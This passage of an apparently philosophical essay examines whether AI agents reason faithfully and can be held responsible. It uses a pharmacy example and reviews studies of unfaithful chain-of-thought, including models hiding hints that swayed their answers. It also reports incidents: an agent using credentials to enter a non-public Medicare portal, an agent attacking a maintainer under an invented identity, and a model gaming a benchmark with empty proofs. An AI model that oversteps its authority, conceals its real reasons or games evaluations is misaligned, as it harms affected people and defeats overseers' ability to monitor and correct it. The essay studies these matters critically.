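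They read this result as a nearly 40 percent chance that a given proof conflicts with the model's own judgements. But the index uses a logarithm, so it is not a probability, and the actual share of conflicting proofs is 19 percent. They also claim that a model scoring below 0.5 is more likely than not to produce a conflicting proof. Five of the nine models score below 0.5, but only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced conflicts in more than half their proofs.

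A model can also score higher on the index by not attempting a proof. The older model o3 scores higher than Claude Opus 4.5, although it solved only half as many hard problems, because it often returned an empty proof, which can't conflict with anything. Counting only failed proofs lowers the index to 0.38 for GPT-5.2 and 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By the index's formula, about 41 percent of GPT-5.2's failed proofs and 73 percent of Gemini's contained a step that the model could recognize as wrong.

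The result shows that these models often fail to apply logic they have already mastered. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that no competent mathematician would reason like this, and that a beginner would make the same mistake in both settings. This overstates the contrast, because people also write things they would correct at once on a second reading.

GPT-5.2's step from "A16 or A15" to "A15" is also a difficulty for Boghossian's account of inference, on which a reasoner must take its premises to support its conclusion. If GPT-5.2 took the premise to support the conclusion while writing the proof, it gave the opposite answer when asked directly. If it never took the premise to support the conclusion, then on his account it wasn't inferring at all. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could more easily treat the error as a lapse, since they allow memory limits and similar factors to interfere with applying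 a rule.

One advantage of the instability is that a model can recognize its own errors if someone shows them to it one at a time. This may work better than asking it to approve a whole piece of its own work, which Mancoridis and Hitzig found unreliable. Nobody has shown that this method works for clinical reasoning, where a bad step rarely has an obvious counterexample.

### Reasoning about "must" and "may"

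A pharmacy agent has to reason about what patients and staff may and must do. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five models, including GPT-4o, on 640 short inferences about obligation and permission. One pattern goes from "you must do this" to "you may do this", and another goes from "you may not do this" to "you don't have to do this". The two are logically equivalent, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other. Without worked examples, GPT-4o accepted the second pattern every time but the first only 57 percent of the time.

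Some of this inconsistency comes from the wording. One question was whether "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o answered no, because a choice suggests the thing is optional. That is a sensible reading, and Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase caused much of the trouble. When the prompt included an example of each pattern, GPT-4o accepted the first pattern 82 percent of the time.

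The answer key is also open to dispute. In the standard logic of obligation, "You must pay your taxes" implies "You must pay your taxes or evade them", but most people find this inference absurd. Philosophers call this Ross's paradox. Ozeki and colleagues follow ordinary judgement and mark the inference invalid, so GPT-4o lost marks for accepting 60 percent of such inferences, though a logician might have accepted them all.

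A clearer weakness is that subject matter affects how well models reason. Ozeki and colleagues filled the same logical patterns with sensible content, content that offends common sense ("It is not obligatory to care for your children") and made-up words. Across the ten patterns that used all three kinds, GPT-4o was right 94 percent of the time on sensible content, 90.5 percent on made-up words and 77 percent on content that offends common sense. Validity depends only on logical form, so the scores should have been about equal. A pharmacy agent with the same bias would reason worst when a correct conclusion looked wrong, for instance when an unusual condition made a common painkiller dangerous. Newer models may have overcome this bias, which a tester could easily check by using surprising cases as well as ordinary ones.

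### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians use programs called proof assistants to check their work, much as ProofGrid checks a model's. In Lean, a widely used one, the user states a theorem in a formal language and gives instructions for proving it. As Arkoudas and Batzoglou explain, Lean turns these into a fully detailed proof that certifies the theorem but that people can hardly read. If the checker works properly, the theorem follows from its assumptions, no matter who wrote the proof or how they reasoned. This is the best case for the view that only output matters, since readers don't have to trust the model at all.

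But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, so somebody still has to confirm that it means what they intended. Suppose an agent proves that a pharmacy's procedure never gives drug B to a patient on drug A, but the formal statement counts a patient as "on A" only if this pharmacy filled the prescription. Even if the proof is correct, a patient who gets A from the hospital could still be given B and end up on a dangerous combination.

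The premises may also be false or contradict one another. In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement, so if the records list Ms Lee both as taking A and as not taking A, a checker will accept a proof that she may take B and another that she may not. Such contradictions are plausible in large databases. A careful user would therefore check that the premises are consistent before relying on anything derived from them.

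Relying on a checked proof also means trusting the checker. Arkoudas and Batzoglou criticize several other logic benchmarks for using newly written code, rather than established systems, to guarantee that their proofs are correct. A proof written in ordinary mathematical prose remains unchecked until somebody formalizes it or experts read it closely.

Much of a pharmacy agent's work can't be formalized. For example, a formal proof can't establish whether a doctor's letter is genuine or whether a patient has understood a question about her medicines. In such cases, the pharmacist has to judge the agent's stated reasons herself, so it matters whether those are its real reasons.

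### Planting a hint

To test whether a model leaves out influences on its answer when it explains its reasoning, a tester can introduce one deliberately. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025, and Young (2026) describes their experiment and repeats it on other models in *Lie to Me*. The model first answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a suggestion from the user. If the hint changes the model's answer, the tester checks whether the model acknowledges the hint in its chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

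In a pharmacy, the agent might refuse Ms Lee drug B, then approve it after somebody adds a note that the senior pharmacist thinks it is fine. The agent explains that the interaction is usually mild, but doesn't mention the note that changed its decision.

The note may be good evidence, since senior pharmacists are usually right. But the omission still matters, because the reader will think two people or systems reached the same view independently. In fact the agent is partly repeating the senior pharmacist, like the physiotherapist who only repeated what Ms Lee's husband had told her.

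Young tested twelve open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29 percent of the runs with a hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. The low rates that Chen and colleagues found therefore do not hold for all reasoning models.

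These rates depend partly on the classification method. When Young classified the same cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. For hints that came from a user's opinion, some of the methods agreed with each other barely more often than chance. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but a gap as wide as 40 versus 90 percent is probably real.

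A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5 percent of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hints' influence and systematically suppress mention of it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

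Whether a model acknowledges an influence may also depend on the kind of influence. Young cites a logic-puzzle study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Chen and colleagues also found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used them more but still mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time. This is worrying because developers commonly train models by rewarding right answers, which doesn't specifically reward them for reporting how they reached those answers.

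### Asking the question the other way round

Planted hints are artificial, and a critic could say that they reveal little about ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where exactly one answer should be yes.

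When asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said no, because India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly said no again, arguing that the comparison makes no sense for places on different continents. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

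The full experiment used 4,834 pairs of questions and fifteen models, each of which answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions: the model answered one question correctly at least 50 percentage points more often than the other, it leaned towards "yes" or "no" across similar questions, and that lean favoured the wrong answer on the question it did worse on. These conditions exclude most random mistakes.

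GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49 percent of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 0.14 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 1.84 percent without extended reasoning, but with a short reasoning budget it failed on only two pairs, or 0.04 percent. It did slightly worse with a much larger budget. With the short budget, it declined to answer some questions for lack of information, whereas with the larger one it invented reasons for a yes or a no.

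To justify their answers, some models changed the facts, such as by giving a film different release dates in the two answers. Others switched arguments, as Gemini did with the river. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models lean towards an answer first and then construct a case for it. But they admit that they haven't established this, because rewording a question might instead change which facts a model recalls, and the model might then reach a different answer by reasoning from those facts.

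Two findings support their explanation. They examined the models' internal activity and found that the lean towards yes or no was partly present before the written reasoning began. A separate paper, *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), reports that Qwen3 models, when comparing two things, often seemed to decide first and then produce numbers to fit. This second finding is only suggestive, because it comes from reading a sample of the models' reasoning.

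The low rates for the best models are encouraging, but they show only that these models rarely contradict themselves in this way. A model with correct stored information about where both places are will get both questions right, and could still write an argument that played no part in its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The models named here date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

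The same researchers found a related fault in solutions to hard mathematical problems. Some models reached a correct answer through an illogical step and presented that step as rigorous, but classified it as illogical when asked about it separately.

### Don't people rationalize too?

People often explain their conclusions badly. Siegel's pizza eater, for instance, could not have named everything that put him off. If we accept such explanations from one another, it may seem unfair to demand better ones from a machine.

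This reply is right that an explanation can be valuable even if it came after the conclusion. A pharmacist may have a hunch that a prescription is wrong, look it up and find a dangerous interaction. The interaction is a good reason to refuse the drug, and it may become her actual reason. In that case, she will change her mind if the reference book turns out to be wrong about it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) similarly notes that knowing whether a model's reasoning came after its conclusion is not enough to tell whether the reasoning is faithful.

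But the reply doesn't justify relying on a model's explanations. If a pharmacist's account of her own reasons is unreliable, that is an argument for having a second pharmacist check the prescription, not for believing her or the agent. Developers also hope to monitor the chain of thought for signs of danger, which nobody attempts with people, and an omission that would be harmless in conversation could make that monitoring fail.

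Monitoring doesn't require perfect faithfulness, however. Young reports an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can be very informative even if it only tends to reveal the behaviour that matters for safety. If the agent at PocketOS had written that it was about to delete a storage volume without checking what was on it, a monitor could have stopped the deletion, even if the text didn't fully explain the decision. A warning in the text is therefore useful evidence of danger, though finding none is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe.

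### What was the answer based on?

If a hint changed an agent's answer, the answer depended on the hint, but the agent's stated argument may still be the answer's basis, meaning the reason the agent actually held it. Similarly, a colleague's remark may lead a pharmacist to the right page of a reference book, and she may then base her answer on what she reads there rather than on the remark.

The reversed questions are stronger evidence. If Gemini had answered no to the first question because it compares places by hemisphere, it should have answered yes to the second. The model's lean towards "no" may have affected only which argument it found, with each answer then based on the argument written in that conversation. Even so, the model would be a poor reasoner, because it would be choosing its standards to suit a conclusion.

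A more direct test, described in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, is to cut a chain of thought off after each sentence and make the model answer at that point. If the answer has stopped changing by the second sentence, the remaining sentences probably made no difference to it. In other experiments that Young cites, researchers insert a mistake into the reasoning and check whether it carries through to the answer. How much the answer depends on the written steps varies considerably by task.

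One thought can depend on another without being based on it, as with Boghossian's habitual depressive, whose thoughts depend on one another though he infers nothing. Because these tests check for dependence, they can more easily show that a stated reason was not the real one than that it was.

A pharmacist can apply the same idea without seeing the chain of thought. If the agent says it refuses drug B because Ms Lee is on drug A, the pharmacist can remove drug A from a copy of the record and ask again. If the agent still refuses, drug A was not its only reason and may not have been a reason at all.

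## Can an AI system be held responsible for its reasoning, and who answers if it cannot?

Suppose an agent clears Ms Lee for drug B because of her file's place in the queue, and she falls ill. A pharmacist who discovers this knows that the agent reasoned badly, but not yet whether it is responsible for doing so. A badly adjusted scale can also do harm, and nobody holds the scale responsible. Philosophers have several accounts of what makes people responsible for their beliefs, and an AI agent comes closer to meeting the conditions of some accounts than others.

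### Beliefs that nobody chooses

The philosopher William Alston argued in the 1980s that nobody has duties about what to believe. People can have a duty to do something only if they can choose whether to do it, and they don't choose their beliefs. If somebody offered a pharmacist a fortune to believe that drug B cures baldness, she could say that it does, but she couldn't make herself believe it. Alston accepted that people influence their beliefs indirectly, for instance by deciding how much evidence to gather. He also thought that a belief can be good or bad without anyone having a duty to hold it. Buckley (2025), in *On the Relevance of Self-Disclosure for Epistemic Responsibility*, compares this kind of assessment to calling a knife good or bad, which doesn't hold the knife accountable.

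Alston's argument applies to people as much as to machines. Neither the pharmacy agent nor the pharmacist can simply decide to believe that B is safe, so if lack of choice excuses the agent, it excuses her too. Both might still have duties about what to look up.

Pamela Hieronymi argued in 2008 that people are responsible for their beliefs even though they can't choose them. In her view, the same feature of belief explains both. To believe that B is safe is to have settled the question whether it is safe, so others can reasonably ask what settled it. Offering someone a fortune to believe that B cures baldness can't produce the belief, because the money has no bearing on whether B cures baldness.

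Leite reaches a similar view by looking at how people deliberate. He thinks people's ability to change their beliefs by weighing reasons is enough to make praise and blame appropriate, whether or not belief is under voluntary control. He also shows that answering for a belief takes more than citing evidence. Suppose a man cites the holes and collapsed tunnels in his lawn as his reasons for believing it has moles, but when asked whether those are good reasons, he says he has no idea. The holes may be excellent evidence of moles, but he hasn't defended his belief, because he doesn't stand behind the reasons he gave.

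The pharmacy agent would give a better reply than this man, since it would readily write that Ms Lee's record is a good reason to refuse the drug, but writing this proves little. A better test is what the agent does when the pharmacist shows that the record belongs to a different Ms Lee. If it then withdraws its refusal, but would not have done so if the pharmacist had only sounded annoyed, its conclusion is open to reasons in something like Leite's sense. Current models do this imperfectly, and small ones have abandoned right answers when asked only "Are you sure?" But Leite requires only the ability to respond to reasons, and people also give in to pressure.

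A more serious difficulty is that people often ask for reasons later. Ms Lee's daughter may ask a week afterwards, in a new conversation. The system that replies may have a log of the earlier exchange, but it is in much the same position as a pharmacist explaining an absent colleague's decision. On Hieronymi's account, only whoever settled the question can answer for having settled it. A commenter on the forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* concludes that language models can't be responsible for anything, mainly because they don't persist as a coherent thing. That goes too far, since developers could give an agent a lasting record of its reasons. The record would help only if it was faithful and the agent treated those reasons as its own, revising its conclusion when one of them failed.

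### Claims that a speaker must stand by

The American philosopher Robert Brandom thinks that nobody can make a claim without taking responsibility for it. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) explain his account with the example of someone who says that an object is made entirely of copper. She undertakes a *commitment*, which means she ought to accept that the object conducts electricity, deny that it is made of aluminium, and defend her claim if challenged. She also needs an *entitlement* to the claim, which she can show by giving good reasons for it. If she is not entitled to the claim, she must repair or withdraw it.

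Listeners keep track of what each speaker is committed and entitled to, a practice Brandom calls deontic scorekeeping. People can't confer these statuses on themselves. Similarly, whether someone counts as a good chess player depends on the players whose judgement she respects.

Someone who makes a claim is also committed to acting on it. If a two-year-old says the house is on fire but makes no move to grab his favourite toy and leave, that suggests he doesn't understand what he has said. Sparrow and Flenady think something similar is true of ChatGPT, which can say that a red thing isn't green but can't stop at a red light. This argument is weaker against agents, because they can act on what they say. The pharmacy agent, for example, can say that A and B are dangerous together and then refuse to release B.

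An agent can therefore do much of what Brandom expects of a speaker, including drawing out the consequences of a claim, citing a source and retracting a mistake. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no such ability is enough, because undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you and where you bear the consequences of losing your entitlement. On this view, only the people in conversations with language models occupy such a position, and making the models more capable would not change that. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine this position.

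Ability alone doesn't seem to be enough. A law graduate who can argue a case well still can't appear in court without a licence. But licensing someone who couldn't follow an objection would be pointless, so anyone deciding whether to admit machines to the practice would still need to test what they can do. They would also need to know whether losing an entitlement would change how the machine behaved.

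### What does criticism of a believer respond to?

We blame someone who smashes a vase out of malice but not someone who trips and knocks it over. A common explanation is that only the malicious act shows something bad about the person. Most philosophers who write about epistemic blame, which is criticism of somebody as a believer, similarly require the belief to reveal a fault in how the person thinks, such as dogmatism or laziness.

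Buckley argues that we can hold people responsible for beliefs that reveal no such fault. Stubborn Sam denies that humans are changing the climate, although he has plenty of evidence that would persuade him if he considered it carefully. Diligent Doug denies it too, but he lives in a community whose leaders have shut out the evidence, and he researches the subject as well as he can. Buckley doesn't blame Doug, but he thinks we can still hold him responsible by no longer taking his word on the climate. Similarly, someone who drove over the alcohol limit after a reliable friend assured him that his drinks were weak may not deserve resentment, but he still has to pay the fine.

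An agent that relies on an outdated record it cannot check is like Doug, while one that has the doctors' letter about Ms Lee and ignores it is like Sam. In both cases the pharmacist should trust the agent's answers less. But people also trust a slow clock less, and Buckley agrees that this is only a change in how far they rely on it. He thinks Doug is different from a clock because Doug's rational capacities are intact. Doug still takes part in giving and receiving testimony, and his false belief violates the standards of that relationship.

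This reply is more convincing for Sam than for Doug. An outsider discounts Doug's word because his evidence was bad, much as she would discount a thermometer that had been standing in the sun, and it is hard to see how that holds Doug responsible for anything. The clearest difference between Doug and the thermometer is that she can show Doug the missing evidence and expect him to reconsider, but she can also do this with an AI agent that responds well to evidence. However, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, whose account of accountability Buckley partly follows, points out that it is usually bad for a person when others stop taking her word, and nobody has shown that this is bad for an AI agent.

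It may still make more sense to hold a machine to a standard of evidence than to blame it morally. In his dissertation, *Evidence and Epistemic Normativity* (2022), Buckley argues that holding someone to such a standard doesn't have to involve emotions such as resentment. A pharmacist could therefore hold an AI agent to it without supposing that the agent had wronged anyone.

### Doing one's best as the limits change

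None of these accounts offers a practical way to find out whether a machine is committed to a norm. Fleig-Goldstein proposes one that doesn't require reading the machine's beliefs, which he thinks will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. In his view, an AI system is accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms.

He distinguishes such a commitment from conforming behaviour, which he considers neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. Someone who does too little about climate change may still be committed to doing more, provided she accepts criticism and tries to improve. A dog that follows a rule against taking food from the table only until the temptation grows or its owner stops punishing it has at most a very weak commitment to the rule.

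He therefore looks at how a system copes when its task becomes harder or easier, using two definitions:

- A strategy is *resource-rational* if no other strategy available to a system with the same limits would do better at the given goal in the given environment.
- A system has a *meta-reflective capacity* towards a goal if it remains resource-rational when somebody changes its limits.

Anything that impedes a system's performance can count as a limit, including a small memory, hunger or a misleading message from a user. Suppose a chess program can look five moves ahead and uses the best rule of thumb for that depth. If it later becomes able to look fifty moves ahead but keeps using the same rule when a better one is available, it lacks meta-reflective capacity. Fleig-Goldstein claims that having this capacity towards a goal is necessary and sufficient for being committed to that goal.

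Commitments come in degrees. One vegan eats meat if she is very hungry and nothing else is available, another only if she is starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. One commitment is stronger than another if it breaks down under only some of the conditions that break the other. Some commitments can't be ranked this way, such as those of a vegan who gives in only to hunger and one who gives in only to avoid being rude.

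Fleig-Goldstein finds real but limited commitments in language models. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, GPT-3 might agree, whereas GPT-4 kept to the right answer. But some image generators that were asked for a room with no elephant drew an elephant, apologized when the user pointed it out, and drew another. In his view, a system can make a mistake and still have a commitment, but repeating the mistake after every correction shows that the commitment is severely limited.

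How we should respond to a failure depends on the limit that caused it. The table lists his three kinds of limit, with his example of a driver who misses a change in the speed limit and a matching case from the pharmacy.

| Limit | Verdict | The driver | The pharmacy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excusable | Wrong but not blameworthy | Another car was passing him dangerously | It had no way to find out that a record was false |
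| Forgivable | Wrong and blameworthy, but still competent | Trouble at work had overwhelmed him | It skipped a check, but makes the check after a correction |
| Competence-undermining | Wrong but not accountable | He was drunk, and does the same thing twice more | It skips the check again after every correction |

He suggests sorting an agent's limits mainly by how far the agent can reasonably be expected to overcome them. Oddly, this means the worst offenders escape blame. He accepts that society may take away their privileges or confine them, but as a response to incompetence, not because they deserve to suffer.

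We can apply the proposal to the pharmacy agent. Suppose that clearing a dangerous prescription does 100 units of harm on average, and that passing a prescription to the pharmacist does 2 units of harm through delay. While the agent has its database of drug interactions, one in 200 of the prescriptions it would clear is dangerous. The expected harm of clearing one is then 0.5 units, so it should clear them. If the database goes down and the agent has only what it learned in training, one in 20 is dangerous. The expected harm rises to 5 units, so it should pass them on until the database comes back. An agent that kept clearing prescriptions during the outage would fail the test, even though it would be right 95 percent of the time.

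A programmer could get this result with one line of code that tells the agent to pass everything on whenever the database is down. Fleig-Goldstein accepts such consequences. He says a smart toaster that fetched bread when it had none, and ordered more when the bread box was empty, would be committed to toasting bread, though too weakly to be responsible for anything. A tester should therefore change limits that the programmer didn't anticipate, but she will still learn only how the agent behaves under the changes she has tried.

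He discusses the objection that responsible agents must own up to their failures. Chatbots often respond to a correction with "That's an excellent observation" when they should apologize. He replies that a sincere apology depends on recognizing an error as an error, which meta-reflection makes possible. But an agent could recognize its error, correct its method and never tell Ms Lee's daughter. The test measures how well a system pursues a goal, and it doesn't involve anyone to whom the system owes an explanation. It therefore looks more like a test of whether a system is fit to be accountable than proof that the system is accountable.

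### Must a person vouch for the machine?

Sparrow and Flenady deny that current practice, or any better engineering, could make a machine answer for its claims. Their argument uses Brandom's account:

1. To assert something is to do something for which one is responsible.
2. Machines can't be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines can't assert anything, and their outputs aren't testimony.

They conclude that a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only if at least one person accepts responsibility for it. They call the resulting problem the *testimony gap*. If nobody vouches for the output, it is worthless as evidence, but it may be unfair to make someone vouch for an output she cannot check.

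Brandom's example of a parrot shows what they think is missing. The parrot is trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor. But the parrot hasn't committed itself to the thing being coloured, or to it not being green, so it has made no claim that she can ask it to defend.

A person can vouch for a machine without a complete explanation of how it works. It may be enough that she has a record of sound judgement and has watched the machine perform reliably over time. Her position also matters, including whether she belongs to a profession that can assess her judgement. If the output is wrong, she can't answer for it just by saying that she relied on the machine. This is a problem for arrangements like Utah's, in which a clinician can be the named prescriber on a renewal without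 any direct contact with the patient. Unless the clinician has good grounds for thinking the system is reliable, her name adds little reason to trust its output.

The second premise is the most open to dispute. Sparrow and Flenady defend it by arguing that a responsible being must be capable of remorse and a fit object of punishment. We tell remorse from irritation by people's faces, voices and bodies, and Sparrow and Flenady think a machine's body gives us no way to do this. They admit this is controversial, and say their conclusion follows from any account on which machines can't be responsible. But remorse matters much more to moral wrongdoing than to bad reasoning. If Buckley is right that we can hold believers to standards of evidence without resentment, a machine incapable of remorse might still be accountable for how it reasons. Fleig-Goldstein rejects the premise more directly, since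 he thinks a system with strong enough commitments would be accountable.

Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion also seems too strong. A hiker who finds a thermometer in a mountain hut has some reason to believe what it shows, even if she doesn't know who made it. They could answer that she takes responsibility for relying on it. But everyone is responsible in that sense for relying on any evidence, so this wouldn't show that machines are a special case. The example doesn't undermine the more modest claim that when a pharmacist relies on an agent that can't defend its own output, the demand for a defence has to go to a person.

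### The airline and its chatbot

Courts and parliaments have to decide who answers before this dispute is settled. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* recounts that a chatbot on the airline's website suggested customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, but employees later said they couldn't. Moffatt claimed the $880 fare difference, and Air Canada replied that Moffatt hadn't followed the proper procedure.

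British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled against Air Canada in February 2024. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a "separate legal entity", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v Air Canada misrepresentation AI chatbot*, the tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page.

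The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, the tribunal had to find that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the chatbot's information was untrue or misleading, that the airline was negligent in providing it, and that Moffatt relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) adds that the tribunal considered the reliance reasonable. The tribunal didn't expect customers to check one part of a website against another. Mondaq reports that it awarded $812.02.

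None of these findings depends on whether the chatbot reasoned or could answer for anything. The tribunal assessed the airline's care, and the airline had in effect vouched for the chatbot by putting it on its website. The case was easy in one respect, because Air Canada knew its own fare rules and could have checked the chatbot's answers against them. The tribunal didn't have to consider a system whose conclusions nobody at the company could check, or one that did something nobody had asked for.

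### The agent and the Medicare portal

OpenAI had to answer for conduct of that second sort in October 2026. In June, a model it was still training and evaluating was asked to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. Infobae's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026) reports that the model had trouble finding the information and took unauthorized actions. It got into non-public parts of a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, consulted internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records.

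The incident exposes a danger in Fleig-Goldstein's test. An agent that changes its strategy to get past an obstacle shows some of the persistence that he counts as commitment. This agent may have been committed to finding the figures, but it was far too weakly committed to staying within its authority. A tester who measured only its persistence at research could have given it a good score. She would need to test separately whether it respects the limits on its authority when doing so is hard.

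Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines an agent as accountable to a forum if the forum can ask it for information about its actions, discuss that information with it and impose sanctions. Kun's model is Magna Carta, which in 1215 gave 25 barons the power to question the king of England and to enforce their demands with arms. When an AI system can't take part in such a process, a responsible party has to do so for it.

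The forum in this case was an Australian parliamentary committee, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before it on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that he began with an apology. OpenAI had learned in August that its model had accessed the portal on 18 June, but it didn't notify the government until 10 September, when it wrote to a publicly available email address. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said people had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

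These are reasons for the company's delay, and the committee could judge them like anyone else's. Kwon called the breach itself accidental and unintended. That describes the company's attitude, but it doesn't explain why the model broke into the portal when it could have reported that the figures weren't available. A person can apologize for a system and pay for the damage without being able to give the reasons for its decision. To find those reasons, investigators need evidence from the system, such as its chain of thought, and have to judge how faithful that evidence is.

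Accountability was also incomplete by Kun's definition, which requires sanctions, because the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. The committee also depended heavily on the company it was questioning. Information Age reports that Kwon agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. A legal duty to report such incidents would reduce that dependence, and Kwon said OpenAI would support one.

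The process led to some changes, which Kun regards as the real purpose of accountability. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests and notifies those affected before it fully understands an incident. KBC reports that OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

### Would responsible machines let companies off?

If people start calling AI systems responsible, companies may use them as scapegoats. Air Canada's argument shows that the worry is realistic, although the airline lost.

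Holding a machine responsible, however, needn't make a company any less responsible. When a careless pharmacist harms a patient, she and the pharmacy that employs her can both be at fault. Likewise, an agent's responsibility wouldn't excuse the pharmacy that chose it, set it up and failed to supervise it. The practical danger is that an injured patient who had to pursue the agent first might never reach anybody who could pay. An agent has no money to compensate Ms Lee, and a company that blamed it could replace it at little cost.

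Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) think in *No One to Blame* that some companies benefit from this kind of confusion. Drawing on earlier research and interviews with 27 AI professionals, they describe "accountability sinks", systems that absorb blame so that nobody has to answer. They also describe how organizations can protect themselves by presenting AI as objective and independent of human influence. They turned their findings into 20 diagnostic questions and applied them to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, where they found 17 of the 20 conditions that undermine accountability.

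Nguyen and colleagues examined an incident in which an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of an open-source project who had rejected its contribution. The agent used an invented human identity and nobody could identify its operator, so it was the only identifiable actor. They argue that no amount of effort can achieve accountability in such a set-up. As they acknowledge, this is true only while the set-up stays the same. A rule that every agent must have a registered operator would change it.

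The OpenClaw case also shows that denying that machines are responsible isn't enough to protect people. Everyone could agree that the agent wasn't responsible, and the maintainer would still have nobody to confront. The law can require an identifiable person or company to answer for each agent, whatever philosophers decide about the agent's own responsibility.

Such a rule would also discourage companies from blaming the machine. A company that says its agent acted on its own, in a way nobody could have foreseen, is admitting that it could not predict what the agent would do. That gives a regulator good reason to stop the company from running that agent unsupervised.

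## Does trust in an artificial reasoner require more than reliable answers?

If the pharmacy agent is nearly always right and a company pays for its mistakes, Ms Lee can rely on it as she does on the pharmacy's scales. Many philosophers think trust involves more than this kind of reliance, and some conclude that nobody can trust an AI system at all. Others think a good record gives a user all the justification she needs.

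### Relying and trusting

Philosophers usually describe trust as reliance plus something else, though they disagree about what that is. People who rely on the weather not to turn freezing by lunchtime act on an expectation, but they don't hold the weather to any obligation.

Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust requires goodwill as well as reliability. A trustworthy person does what we depend on her to do because she cares about us, so she can betray us, whereas something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. Katherine Hawley's 2019 account replaces goodwill with commitment. If a colleague brings spare sandwiches to work every day, you may come to rely on them and be disappointed when he brings none, but you can't feel betrayed, because he never committed to feeding you. If he had promised you lunch, you could feel betrayed. His motives don't matter on Hawley's account, so he would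 be trustworthy even if he kept his promises only to avoid embarrassment.

On Baier's view, nobody can trust the pharmacy agent unless it has goodwill, and writing kindly to Ms Lee doesn't show that it has any. On Hawley's view, it would need commitments. Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that no proper account of trust fits AI, so we should speak only of reliance. Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, also opposes applying trust to AI, but notes two replies to critics like Ryan. One is that some people do experience trust in AI. The other is that we trust animals and institutions, which aren't human either. The first reply is weak, since people can experience trust in something even when trust doesn't suit it. The second is better, but a guide dog may have something like goodwill, and a hospital is made up of people who make commitments, so neither example shows that we can trust something that has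 no goodwill and makes no commitments.

### Obligations that come from a function

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They think AI systems get obligations from their functions, as hearts do. A heart ought to pump blood and is malfunctioning if it doesn't, even though it has no will and makes no promises.

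A manufactured thing can get its function from its designer's intentions or from its history. Knives are for cutting partly because their makers meant them to cut, and partly because earlier knives did cut, which is why people still make them. When the two conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to history. Their example is a cancer-detecting system whose design leaves it unable to recognize the simplest tumours. It works as designed, but it is plainly less trustworthy than a system that can recognize them. If a system's commitments came only from its design, the two would be equally trustworthy. On Simion and Kelp's view, they differ because cancer detectors have the function of finding tumours, which is why they continue to exist, and the first system fails to perform that function.

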